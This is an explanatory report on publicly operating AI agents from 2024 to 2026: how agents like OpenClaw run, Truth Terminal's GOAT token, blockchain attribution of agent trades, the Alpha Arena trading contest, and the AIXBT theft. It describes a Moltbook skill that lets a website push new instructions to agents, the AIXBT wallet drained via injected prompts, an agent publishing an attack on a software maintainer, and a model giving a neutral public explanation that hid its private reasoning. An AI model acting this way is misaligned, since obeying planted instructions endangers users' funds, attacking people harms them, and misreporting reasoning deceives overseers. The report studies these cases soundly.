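# Publicly documented autonomous AI agents and the traces they left online and in markets, 2024 to 2026

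## What counts as a publicly operating AI agent

An AI agent is a large language model (the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that runs in a loop with tools, so that it chooses and carries out several actions towards a goal. The tools are software functions that do things such as fetch a web page, send an email or sign a payment. Since 2024, people and organisations have let agents operate publicly. These agents have posted on social media, traded crypto tokens, emailed strangers, offered code to volunteer software projects and populated Moltbook, a Reddit-like network only for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Outsiders who encountered this activity had to work out whether an agent was behind it and, if so, how much of it a person had decided.

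### Agents, scripts and people with chatbots

Researchers have not settled what "agent" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) dates the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds it among the leading companies too. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", whereas Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an older, broader usage in computer science that covered any software that pursues a human-given goal by itself, which would include many simple scripts.

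*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agent products, uses a stricter working test. It requires autonomy, the ability to pursue complex goals, direct effects on an environment, and some generality across tasks. To make two of these criteria checkable, it requires that a product reliably manage at least three tool calls by itself from a high-level instruction, and that it be able to change things on a computer as well as talk. The index uses words like "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, and "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, with no claim that an agent has a will of its own. This report uses "decide" in the same limited sense when describing an agent's choice to post.

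A scripted bot repeats steps that a programmer wrote in advance, such as posting the tide table at seven every morning. It is still a scripted bot if its code gets a witty caption from a language model and posts whatever comes back, because the code fixes every step. In an agent, the model's output determines which tool runs next, and the tool's result goes back to the model to determine the step after that. When a person uses a chatbot to write a post, the person asks for the text, reads it and pastes it in, and the model never operates the account. All three arrangements can produce identical posts.

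In this report, the operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent up, pays for it and can stop it. Other writers use the word for a user who directs every step, but an operator as defined here may ignore the agent for days. The operator is usually not the company that trained the model.

A trace is any record of an agent's activity that someone other than its operator can observe, such as a timestamped post, an email in the recipient's inbox, an entry on a blockchain (a public ledger of transactions), or a line in a website's server log. Transcripts and memory files on the operator's machine become traces only if the operator publishes them. Some traces can be linked to a particular product. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signs each web request so that a site can verify its origin, but Staufer and colleagues found no other product among the 30 that does this, and six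 present themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. Blockchains show every payment, but the addresses carry no names, and Marino and Juels point out that this may make it hard to tell an agent's transactions from a human's.

### Four decisions

Autonomy is the degree to which the agent, and not a person, decides what to do, when to do it and whether to release it. Engineers have graded autonomy for decades, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment. For AI agents, the framework and Staufer and colleagues both use the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which are defined by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user directs the work. At the levels above that, the user collaborates, then gives advice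 when consulted, then only approves risky steps, and finally only watches. Feng, McDonald and Zhang mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A weak agent that does calculations in the background all day without supervision has much more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before each action.

The scale requires knowing what the user is doing, so it suits designers but not someone looking at an account from outside. A single level can also combine choices that different parties made. It helps to split autonomy into four decisions: goal, content, timing and release.

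Suppose a birdwatcher, Ines, sets up an agent to run an account called Marsh Notes. She may set the goal herself by telling the agent to publicise the herons on her local marsh, or she may tell it only to make something of the account, and it might then choose to campaign against a planned car park. She can dictate the content and leave the agent to tidy the wording, or the agent can read through a sightings database, pick a bird and write the post itself. Ines controls the timing if the agent runs only when she messages it. If it wakes every half hour and judges whether there is anything to post, the agent largely controls the timing, though she set the timer. Drafts may wait in a folder for her approval, or the agent may post them without anyone checking.

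That makes sixteen combinations, and any of them could produce the same post about the heron. A person using a chatbot decides the goal, the timing and the release, and leaves some of the content to the chatbot. The programmer of a scripted bot makes all four decisions before the program runs, except perhaps some of the wording.

Claims that an agent acted "autonomously" often don't cover all four. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on the software's design and the platform's documentation, that humans cannot directly write posts, comment or vote on Moltbook. If so, the agent's software took the final step in each of these actions, but the owner could still have told it what to post and when. The programmer Simon Willison, in *4 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026), raised the same difficulty about MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on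 a software maintainer. He thought such an agent might do this on its own, but that a person could also easily prompt it to do so and stay in full control.

### How an OpenClaw agent runs

Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns agents that run on OpenClaw, open-source software by Peter Steinberger, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Willison (2026) reported in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that OpenClaw was two months old on 30 January 2026 and had over 114,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. It runs on the operator's own computer or a rented server, connects to messaging apps, and usually sends its text to a model hosted by a company such as Anthropic. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by the Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that ran several of these agents, describes OpenClaw's core as a set of text files that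 give the model a lasting identity and memory.

The agents of early 2026 ran roughly as OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page described the cycle in May of that year:

1. A timer, the heartbeat, fires. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, and it runs day and night unless the operator sets active hours.
2. The software sends the model a fixed message, in the place where a user's message would go. It tells the model to read a short checklist called HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly, and to return a set acknowledgement if nothing needs attention.
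3. The model works with its files in view. SOUL.md, which describes its personality and rules, and AGENTS.md, which holds its operating instructions, load at the start of every session. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* page also recommends reading the memory logs for today and yesterday; a further file, MEMORY.md, keeps long-term notes.
4. The agent looks at whatever the checklist names, such as an inbox, a calendar or a social feed.
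5. It calls tools, one after another, and reads each result before the next call. Or it returns the acknowledgement, which the software drops.
6. Nothing more happens until the next tick, unless a message or some other event wakes the agent sooner.

Steps 5 and 6 both affect how the traces can be read. Under step 5, an agent wakes 48 times a day at the default interval, and most of those wakes may leave nothing that an outsider can see. The public record shows only the times it acted. Under step 6, the operator can message the agent at any moment and have it post through the same account with the same tools.

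The files make it harder to tell who decided what. OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md template* includes instructions for the agent to have opinions and to check before taking public actions that nobody requested. It also includes the line that the file "is yours to evolve", with an instruction to let the user know about any change. So the personality behind a post may come from the operator's wording, the default wording, or a text that the agent has rewritten over several weeks, and readers can't tell which from the post alone.

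Third parties can also give an agent instructions. An operator joined Moltbook by sending the agent a link to a "skill", a bundle of plain-text instructions. Willison showed that these instructions had the agent add an item to its own checklist, which was to fetch a file from moltbook.com and follow it if at least four hours had passed since the last visit. Whoever controlled the website could therefore give new instructions to every agent that had installed the skill, which worried Willison.

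OpenClaw's defaults have since changed. The May documentation described the standard heartbeat prompt as intentionally broad, while OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page of October 2026 describes it as intentionally narrow. Recurring checks now need their own scheduled job, and operators have to switch on proactive behaviour. If an agent on a fresh installation posts without being asked in late 2026, that is therefore somewhat better evidence of its operator's wishes than it was in January.

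### A short timeline

The sequence starts in mid-2024, when Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, began posting. The 2026 entries from Marino and Juels come from a later revision of their paper.

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | A wallet attributed to Truth Terminal holds GOAT, a joke token that the account promotes | Marino and Juels |
| 2025 | An attacker gets AIxbt, an agent that owns cryptocurrency, to send away about $100,000 worth of ether | Marino and Juels |
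| About November 2025 | OpenClaw appears, under an earlier name | Willison |
| December 2025 | Agents in AI Village, a public experiment, send unrequested "acts of kindness" to well-known programmers | Willison |
| 28 January 2026 | Moltbook opens | Luo and colleagues |
| 11 February 2026 | MJ Rathbun publishes its attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had turned down its code | Willison |
| Early 2026 | Lobstar Wilde, an OpenClaw agent, sends tokens worth $450,000 in place of a $100 tip | Marino and Juels |
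| By October 2026 | OpenClaw makes proactive heartbeat behaviour opt-in | OpenClaw |

### Declared or not, and with a known operator or not

A declared agent is one identified as an AI in its account or messages. The cases fall into four groups, based on whether the agent is declared and whether outsiders know who operates it.

| | Operator known | Operator unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Declared** | AI Village, which the non-profit Sage runs | MJ Rathbun, as things stood in mid-February 2026 |
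| **Undeclared** | Comet, the AI company Perplexity's browser agent, on Amazon's site | Suspected hacking agents that Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, logged on a decoy server |

A covert deployment is an agent run so that outsiders do not know it is an agent or do not know who runs it. An agent that says it is an AI can still be covert if its operator is unknown. The cells record what outsiders knew at a given date, so cases can move between them. For example, Shambaugh publicly asked MJ Rathbun's operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. A reply that gave the operator's name would have moved the case one cell to the left. Most agents that posted on Moltbook were in the top-left cell from the start because the site linked them to their owners' accounts on X.

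Comet is a little hard to classify because Perplexity makes the product, but the shopper who starts it is closer to being its operator. According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon threatened legal action because the agent did not identify itself. The case shows that an agent can go undeclared even when its operator has nothing to hide. For 21 of the 30 products in the same index, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI is at work, so this lack of documentation is common among ordinary commercial tools.

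Nobody knows how many agents belong in the bottom right cell. In *Into the mist*, an essay on Moltbook, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark assumes that "synthetic minds" already run social media accounts for purposes that include crypto scams. He may well be right, but he gives no count. Researchers can study only the agents that announced themselves or were caught. Any conclusion about the others requires an argument that they resemble the known ones in the relevant respect.

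## Truth Terminal and what public records confirm about it

In mid-2024, Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, gave the language model Truth Terminal (also known as Terminal of Truths) its X account. By that October, strangers had sent the model cryptocurrency worth more than a million dollars, and many press reports described an AI that had got rich by itself. Anyone can check the dated posts and payments, but Ayrey's part in them is much harder to check because most of what outsiders know about it comes from him.

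### The model and the grant

The project began with Infinite Backrooms, in which Ayrey let copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talk to each other for long stretches as if at a computer's command line. Ettinger reports in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become* that the conversations produced a mock religion, the "Goatse of Gnosis", named after a notorious shock image of the early web. Lazar (2024) reports in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that Ayrey expanded on the religion in a paper he co-wrote with Claude.

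Ayrey then fine-tuned Llama 70B, a freely downloadable model from Meta, by training it further on his own conversations with Claude. He told Agnew in the interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that the training data was "maybe 500 megabytes". He told Pirate Wires that he had wanted a clone of himself, but that a coding error oversampled the moments when something he said made Claude refuse. Those moments made up most of the training data, and the clone came out as a crude, attention-seeking version of him. If he is right, a programming mistake explains much of the account's character, though nobody can confirm this from the posts alone.

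The journalist Burt Helm reports that the account had only a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed it in the summer of 2024 and began chatting with it. In July it posted that the two were discussing whether he might buy the bot and set it free. Andreessen offered a grant instead. The account replied with a list that included $10,000 to $15,000 for tuning the model, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent 0.86643115 bitcoin, then worth about $50,000.

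The grant is the best-documented event in the story. Andreessen described it in *Truth Terminal*, a podcast episode from his firm (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), and International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Ayrey confirmed the money had arrived. The transfer is also on the Bitcoin ledger. The recipient is less clear. Ettinger writes that the money went to the bot "or to Ayrey", and that whoever controlled the wallet then moved most of it through a series of other wallets. The ledger doesn't show who controlled the wallet. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* adds that the model first gave Andreessen an invented bitcoin address and that Ayrey then supplied a real one. That is plausible, because language models often make up such strings, but MDZ gives no source.

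### GOAT

During the talks with Andreessen, the account had also pitched its own token, open only to people who had engaged with it enough. Squiffs writes in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that users then courted the account in the hope of getting the token early. Lazar notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he meant to do something similar.

On 10 October 2024, a user of Pump.fun, a site where anyone can launch a token on the Solana blockchain, created Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). It was a memecoin, a token whose value depends almost entirely on the attention a joke attracts. The creator was apparently someone other than Ayrey. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* identifies the creator only by the username @EZX7c1, which doesn't show whether the two knew each other, and Ettinger says only that the people behind GOAT were "supposedly unaffiliated" with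 Ayrey. Andreessen denied any connection to the token.

Traders who had bought GOAT coaxed the account into discussing it, and it eventually posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." An X user asked for a Solana address to send tokens to, and the account replied with one. By the middle of October the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000, according to *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) by Arkham, a blockchain analysis company. Ettinger put the wallet at just under $500,000 at about the same time. Both figures fit the same number of tokens, at roughly 33 cents each for Arkham's and 25 cents for Ettinger's. All of these tokens were gifts, and the agent had earned nothing by trading.

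A widely shared post credited Truth Terminal with spawning GOAT, a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. That figure was GOAT's market value, which is the price of one token multiplied by the number in existence. Some readers mistook it for the agent's own fortune, but the agent's wallet held about 0.2% of the one billion tokens.

Reports also differ on GOAT's peak market value. Lazar gave a figure of almost $900 million on 25 October, and Thuo (2024), in *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token*, gave $940 million on 29 October. Fortune (2024) put the peak at $1.3 billion in November. The dated price records in CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* and CryptoRank's *Goatseus Maximus* show that the price peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, which made GOAT worth $1.36 billion. The October articles were published before that peak.

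The third column below multiplies each price by 1.93 million tokens to show what the wallet's GOAT would have been worth if nobody had added or sold any.

| Date | Price of one GOAT | 1.93 million GOAT | Source for the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 | $1.0 million | Lazar |
| 17 November 2024 | $1.36 | $2.6 million | CoinMarketCap |
| 19 December 2024 | about $0.51 | $980,000 | Fortune, from market value |
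| 7 April 2025 | $0.0365 | $70,000 | CryptoRank |
| April 2026 | $0.01885 | $36,000 | CoinMarketCap |
| Second half of 2026 | about $0.014 | $27,000 | CoinGecko |

### Who decided what

Squiffs called the account "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence". Horowitz and Andreessen called it an autonomous chatbot that posts independently, and Blockworks described the endorsement as an "apparently independent choice". Ayrey's statements are hard to reconcile with these descriptions. Considering goal, content, timing and release separately makes the differences clearer.

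Truth Terminal's goal came from several sources. The mock religion came out of the Claude conversations, and Ayrey developed it and trained the model on text full of his own provocations. Nobody seems to have instructed the model to promote GOAT, but traders pushed it hard in that direction. When users complained, Ayrey replied that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" and that he would have to rethink how the model handled mentions. So the replies the model saw were steering it, and Ayrey could change which ones it saw.

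The model wrote the words, but Ayrey helped choose which ones to keep. "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions," he told Agnew. A language model can continue the same text in many ways, and each continuation is a branch. If the model produces four continuations at each of five points in a post, someone who picks one each time is choosing among 1,024 possible posts without typing a word. With enough branches, the person choosing can determine most of what a post says. Ayrey didn't say how many branches he usually looked at, so the size of his contribution is unknown.

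Lazar reports that Ayrey selected which posts the model replied to, so Ayrey controlled at least part of the timing. Arkham describes the agent as running in a continuous loop of reading and posting. It is unclear whether a timer or Ayrey triggered ordinary posts.

The accounts conflict most over how Ayrey controlled what the bot posted. Thuo says the bot posted with his approval. Lazar says it could post whatever it wanted, except that Ayrey stepped in to filter out racism. According to Ettinger, Ayrey said he had the account's log-ins but didn't post to it, and had deleted only two posts, both with the goatse image. These descriptions don't quite match, since approval happens before a post appears and deletion happens afterwards. Perhaps he vetted the replies and let other posts through, or perhaps his practice changed between June and October. In either case, the two deletions don't show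 how many drafts he held back. Drafts that never appear leave no trace, although other users can save a post before its owner deletes it.

Truth Terminal also depended on Ayrey to move money. People tried to trick it into sending them funds, which Lazar calls pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey. In October 2024 Ayrey said he would add software to let the model read its balance and act on it, which suggests it couldn't do so before then.

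| Claim | Who vouches for it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin | Andreessen and Ayrey | The transfer |
| The account endorsed GOAT | Anyone who saw the post | The post and its date |
| People sent GOAT to the wallet | Arkham | The transfers, and the post giving the address |
| A stranger created GOAT | Press reports | A username and an address, but no name |
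| The model wrote the posts | Ayrey | Nothing directly |
| Ayrey never posted as the bot | Ayrey | Nothing directly |

Investors' money depended on the claims in the last two rows, and they had little evidence for judging them. GOAT's price once plunged because someone noticed a spelling mistake in a post and concluded that a person had written it. Spelling was a bad test because, as Lazar points out, language models make spelling mistakes too. A person can also paste in flawless text from a chatbot. The price later recovered to a new high without any new evidence about authorship, so neither movement is evidence of who wrote the post.

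### The hijacking of Ayrey's account

On 29 October 2024 an attacker took over Ayrey's personal X account, which was separate from Truth Terminal's. Thuo attributes the breach to a SIM swap. In a SIM swap, the attacker gets a mobile carrier to move the victim's phone number to another SIM card and can then receive the victim's security codes. The attacker used Ayrey's account to post a cryptic announcement of an "Infinite Backrooms" token, IB, with an image showing the token's blockchain address.

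IB's market value quickly reached $25 million. The wallet that launched it had bought 124.6 million tokens for $38,400 at the start. Within 45 minutes of the surge, it sold them all for a profit of more than $600,000. The price fell 98%. Ayrey got the account back, lost it again, then recovered it and deleted the posts.

IB was only the first part of the fraud. The pseudonymous blockchain investigator ZachXBT (2024), in *ZachXBT's latest investigation*, counted six tokens over several days and put the takings at $2.178 million. He traced the money from wallet to wallet, matching withdrawals to deposits by their timing where the thieves had used instant exchange services to break the trail. One address that had bought into the tokens sent 169 SOL, Solana's currency, to a deposit address at an online casino on 30 October. The same deposit address had received money from hijackings of other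 accounts, including those of McDonald's and the singer Usher. Another $750,000 went to a second casino address.

The Defiant reported in late November that ZachXBT had accused a former professional Fortnite player of running the scheme. The links between the wallets are on the public ledger, but ZachXBT also relied on recordings of the player gambling to connect the wallets to a person.

Ayrey's followers needed to know within minutes whether his account had been hijacked, and this was hard to tell from the posts. The Block's *String of X hijacks continues as hackers access accounts of Litecoin* lists the usual signs of a hijacked account as a sudden token launch or giveaway and locked replies, so that nobody can post a warning. The posts did announce a sudden launch, which would have looked odd on most people's accounts, but Ayrey had talked of a token in August, his bot had pitched one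 to Andreessen, and GOAT had just made early buyers rich. A cryptic tone was also normal for him.

A better warning was on the blockchain, where anyone who looked up IB before buying could have seen that one wallet held a large block of it, about an eighth of the supply if IB, like GOAT, had a billion tokens. Followers could also have waited for Truth Terminal's account to mention the token, or for a transaction from the wallet already tied to Truth Terminal. Neither check was foolproof, since Ayrey held the log-ins for both accounts and an attacker with his phone number might have reached Truth Terminal's too. But faking either one would have taken more than a single stolen account.

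The hijacker posted from Ayrey's account, so readers saw the same name and picture whoever was typing. The sales of IB showed that something was wrong, and ZachXBT published his case about who was responsible about a month later. If the hijacker had only wanted to spread an opinion, there would have been no sales to trace.

### Since 2024

GOAT has lost about 99% of its peak value. In October 2024 Ayrey said he planned to give Truth Terminal legal authority over its wallet. A June 2026 version of MDZ's article still describes the agent as stuck in a legal void and unable to spend its money, which suggests the plan hadn't been carried out by then. The article also says, again without a source, that the agent made $66 million. The 1.93 million GOAT were never worth more than about $2.6 million, so nearly all of the $66 million would have had to come from other tokens.

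It is unclear whether the account was still posting in late 2026 or what the wallet held. Both are easy to check, the first on X and the second on the Solana ledger, but a new post would not show whether Ayrey still chooses the branches.

### How far to trust the creator

Ayrey had reasons to overstate the bot's independence. He reported holding 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000 in late October 2024, and the spelling-mistake episode had shown that the price could drop when buyers suspected a human author. If the bot acted on its own, he could also deny having promoted a token he owned. His claim that he never posted as the bot therefore deserves caution. He also admitted that he picked branches, filtered posts and chose the replies, which is more believable because saying so helped him in neither respect.

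On that reading, Truth Terminal was a model that wrote striking text, with a person who chose among its drafts and handled its money. The case shows that such a pairing can attract a large audience and a lot of money from strangers, at least with a famous investor's help and when traders are looking for the next joke. We can't tell from it how often that happens, because nobody wrote articles about the bots that stayed at a few dozen followers. It also doesn't show that the model could have done the same without Ayrey. This matters for covert deployment because an operator seeking similar influence could also choose the drafts by hand, and the public would see only the posts he let through.

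## Blockchain records of agents that traded or held tokens

Truth Terminal depended on Ayrey to move its money. Many agents launched over the following year came with software that could sign payments directly. Outsiders can look up every trade these agents' wallets made. However, the ledger records only which key signed each trade, and a person and a program can use the same key.

### What a ledger entry records

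An ordinary blockchain account rests on a pair of linked numbers, a secret private key and a public key from which the account's address derives. On Ethereum, as Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Web 4.0*, one private key controls the account, and its holder must sign every transaction separately. A wallet is the software that keeps the key and does the signing. To make a payment, it writes a message with the recipient and the amount, and computes a signature from the message and the private key. The computers that maintain the ledger then run a check:

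Verify(public key, message, signature) → valid or invalid

A valid signature shows that something with access to the private key signed that exact message, but not who or what asked for the signature.

Suppose Tomas runs an agent called Copperfinch and has posted its wallet address on its website. One Tuesday the wallet buys KELP, an invented token, from a pool, which is a program on the blockchain that holds two currencies and swaps one for the other. Anyone can look up the entry:

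| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signing address | Copperfinch's wallet |
| Counterparty | A pool holding SOL and KELP |
| Amounts | 12 SOL out, 40,000 KELP in |
| Time | 14:03:20 UTC |
| Signature | Valid for Copperfinch's wallet |

The model may have read that KELP was falling and called its swap tool. A script with no language model might have been set to buy 12 SOL's worth whenever the price dropped by 5%. Tomas might have messaged the agent and told it to buy, or loaded the same key into an app on his phone and made the swap himself. A thief might have copied the key. Solana's signature scheme always produces the same signature from the same key and message, so the entries would be identical if each of them had submitted the same message.

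In practice the messages might differ a little, because Tomas's phone app might use a different exchange from the agent's code, or he might prefer round numbers. A wallet that trades every few minutes, day and night, for months is probably run by software. But these clues can't show whether that software is a language model or a script, and someone could easily produce them to pass a script off as an agent.

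Estimates of how much agents trade are uncertain because the ledger doesn't label agents, so any figure depends on assumptions about which addresses belong to them. DWF Labs, a crypto investment firm, estimated in *Will Agents take over DeFi?* (2026) that agents account for 19% of all blockchain activity. The firm also concedes that "true end-to-end autonomy remains unrealized". The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes automation from autonomy. A wallet gives an agent automation because the agent can pay without a person approving each payment, but the operator can still shut down the server the agent runs on.

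### How an agent gets a wallet

ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol are the best-known ways to build a crypto agent. In May 2026, researchers at IC3, a university research initiative on blockchains, published a close study of both.

ElizaOS is an open-source toolkit, and an agent built with it can do only what its plugins allow. A developer who wants the agent to trade installs a plugin for a blockchain such as Solana and gives the plugin access to a private key. The model can then trigger a transfer or a swap, and the plugin builds and signs the transaction. Without such a plugin, the agent can post about trades but can't make them.

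Virtuals is a platform on Base, a network built on Ethereum, where people launch agents together with tokens that the public can buy. Its decision software, GAME, has a planner that chooses among specialised workers, and each worker runs a series of functions that may include transactions. Here too, the developer has to add the trading functions. Virtuals also gives every agent a unique token, separate from the one the public can buy, with a wallet address attached. Under the technical standard it uses, whoever owns the unique token controls the wallet. A Virtuals agent therefore has an address from the start, whether or not its code can spend anything.

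An agent can have a valuable token and a public wallet and still be unable to trade. Even when it can trade, its operator can usually act in its place. In *VET Your Agent* (2025), Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, security researchers at Oxford, reviewed seven platforms for "autonomous agents" and found that none fully removed the need to trust whoever runs the agent's software. On GAME, the operator controls execution. ElizaOS users also have to trust the operator by default, though experimental add-ons would limit the operator's power. The paper also cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

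### What the IC3 study found

The IC3 researchers started with more than 1,900 crypto projects tagged as AI, kept those concerned with investing, and picked 10 to represent a range of strategies and openness to inspection. Only 3 of the 10 were actively trading pooled funds.

The financial analysis covered a separate set of 11 projects on Solana, including Truth Terminal. Each had its own token and an agent treasury, meaning a wallet publicly attributed to the agent or its project. The researchers followed these treasuries and the 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens. The study period began in October 2024, and the last valuation was at the end of February 2026.

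By then the treasuries had gained $34.3 million, largely on paper, and the token holders had lost a combined $191.7 million. A treasury mostly holds other projects' tokens, while the public holds the agent's own. The value of an agent's token can have very little to do with the size of its treasury. The token of Axelrod, a Virtuals agent also in the study, peaked at a total value of $22.7 million, but its treasury never held more than $2,244. A rising token price therefore did not show that the agent was trading well, or trading at all.

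About 28% of holders made money, and the top 1% of those winners, 2,590 wallets, took 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* shortened this to "the top 1%", but the group is about 0.3% of all holders. The median holder in every project lost between $0 and $30.

The losses were also lopsided. The last column below gives the totals published in the study, where available. The other totals are each project's average result multiplied by its number of holders.

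| Project | Wallets | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$165.8 million |
| ai16z (later renamed ElizaOS) | 323,320 | −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$24.1 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$8.4 million |
| Seven others | 81,642 | −$53.9 million |

Aiccelerate DAO had about 1% of the wallets but accounted for 86% of the net loss. One of its wallets shows a loss of $56.7 million.

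Figures like that partly reflect how the researchers measured profit. They had each wallet's balance at the end of each day, but not its individual trades. They counted any increase as a purchase at that day's median price and any decrease as a sale, and assumed that a wallet sold its oldest tokens first. The result for a wallet was then:

result = Σ n × (sale price − purchase price) + (tokens still held × current price − their cost)

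Here n is the number of tokens in each matched purchase and sale. Under this rule, a wallet that was given 1,000 tokens when the price was $2 and still holds them at $0.10 shows a loss of $1,900, although its owner paid nothing. Truth Terminal's treasury, which strangers filled with gifts, shows a loss in the study, and the rule may be the reason. The study doesn't identify the wallets' owners, so some of the largest losses could also belong to insiders who got their tokens free, or to exchanges holding coins for customers. Holders as a group probably lost money, since the agents' tokens had fallen 93% on average from their peaks, but I would treat $191.7 million as a rough figure.

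The researchers could not establish from the public record whether an agent, a person or some other program had ordered the trades, even for projects with known wallets. The study's wording of this result varies. In one version, the abstract says that "many" projects lack clear evidence of autonomous trading, while the conclusion says that most agents do not trade autonomously. The Defiant wrote of "no clear evidence" in its text and "no evidence" in its headline. The blockchain data support only the weaker claim that clear evidence is lacking. The ledger would have looked the same if every one of these agents had traded entirely on its own, so the lack of proof there is almost no evidence of how many did.

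The evidence for the stronger claim comes from interviews with the teams behind the two platforms. The Eliza team told the researchers that current agents could not trade effectively without human insight. The Virtuals team said most of its agents were basic connections to outside services, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level". More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals by September 2025. Both teams had a commercial reason to exaggerate what their agents could do, so these admissions are fairly credible, but they are the teams' impressions and are not based on a count.

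Two of the researchers work for a crypto investor, which gives them a stake in the sector's reputation, though their findings are hardly favorable to it. The researchers also deliberately chose projects with public wallets and visible trades, so the 11 treasuries are a poor guide to the average AI-tagged project. This selection strengthens the result on attribution, however, because outsiders had the best chance of checking these projects.

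ERC-8004, a standard for public agent registries that reached Ethereum in January 2026, lets anyone list an agent's identity on the blockchain and lets others rate the agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) covers every entry up to 13 May 2026 on the three blockchains that host the registry, and reports that registrations far outnumber genuine agents.

### Alpha Arena

In October 2025, in a contest called Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange whose trades outsiders can verify. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model the same instructions, recent prices for six coins and the state of its account. The model could bet on a price rising or falling, hold, or close a position. It had to choose the size of each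 bet, rate its confidence and write an exit plan. The program then passed the decision to the exchange.

On the morning of 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bet that bitcoin would rise, taking a position of 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, mostly with borrowed money. The planned exits were $111,000 for a profit and $106,361 for a loss. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the program prompted the model 443 times, and each time it kept the position. The price then reached $111,000 and the position closed automatically, for a gain of about $1,840 before fees.

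Nof1 published the market data, the model's reasoning and its decision, and anyone could compare the decision with the trade on Hyperliquid. A reader who had saved the exit plan on 19 October could confirm the next day that the position closed where planned. This is good evidence that the published decisions drove the trades, but weaker evidence that Claude wrote them. Readers have only Nof1's word that Claude did, and that there was "zero human intervention". They cannot rerun the model to check because Nof1 kept the system prompt (the model's general instructions) private.

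Each model chose its own trades, but people at Nof1 had also partly shaped its trading style before the contest began. Nof1 set the goal of maximising profit, chose the coins and decided how often to consult the models. In early trials the models traded so often that fees consumed their gains, so Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer and larger bets. It also found the models very sensitive to small changes in wording.

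The published reasons may also be unreliable. In a test version, Nof1 let another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, hold no more than three times in a row. The model's private reasoning contained complaints about the limit, but it announced a new trading plan with a neutral explanation and then went back to holding. Someone who saw only the explanation would have misunderstood the decision.

The season ended on 3 November. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money. The six models' combined balance fell from $60,000 to about $42,300. Two weeks of trading by 2025 models is weak evidence of how well today's models would do, and Nof1 warned against concluding much from one short run. The results also don't show whether an AI or a person made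 the trades, since a person could just as easily have lost the money.

### The AIXBT theft

AIXBT is a Virtuals agent that comments on crypto markets. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an intruder reportedly accessed its control panel at 2:00 UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued two fraudulent prompts. The agent then sent 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, out of its wallet.

The agent's maintainer, who uses the name 0rxbt, called this a "dashboard access hack" and "not a result of agent manipulation", according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*. Marino and Juels instead class the theft as command injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a system's input. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust such an agent with money, because anyone could attempt the theft if a reply on X was enough to make AIXBT pay, whereas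 better passwords might have prevented it if the intruder had to break into the dashboard first.

Either version would appear on the ledger as a valid payment from AIXBT's wallet. The dashboard's access logs could show which is true, but outsiders have only the maintainer's account. 0rxbt had a reason to prefer the break-in story, because AIXBT's token depended on confidence in the agent, but the account may well be accurate. *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, a July 2026 study, makes the general point that a blockchain alone cannot establish whether someone manipulated an agent or the agent stayed within its instructions.

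If 0rxbt's account of the theft is right, someone with access to AIXBT's dashboard could give the agent an instruction, and the agent would carry it out from its own wallet. The maintainers had that access every day, so outsiders can't assume that the agent chose its earlier payments, though there is no sign that the maintainers ordered any of them.

### Proving that software made the trade

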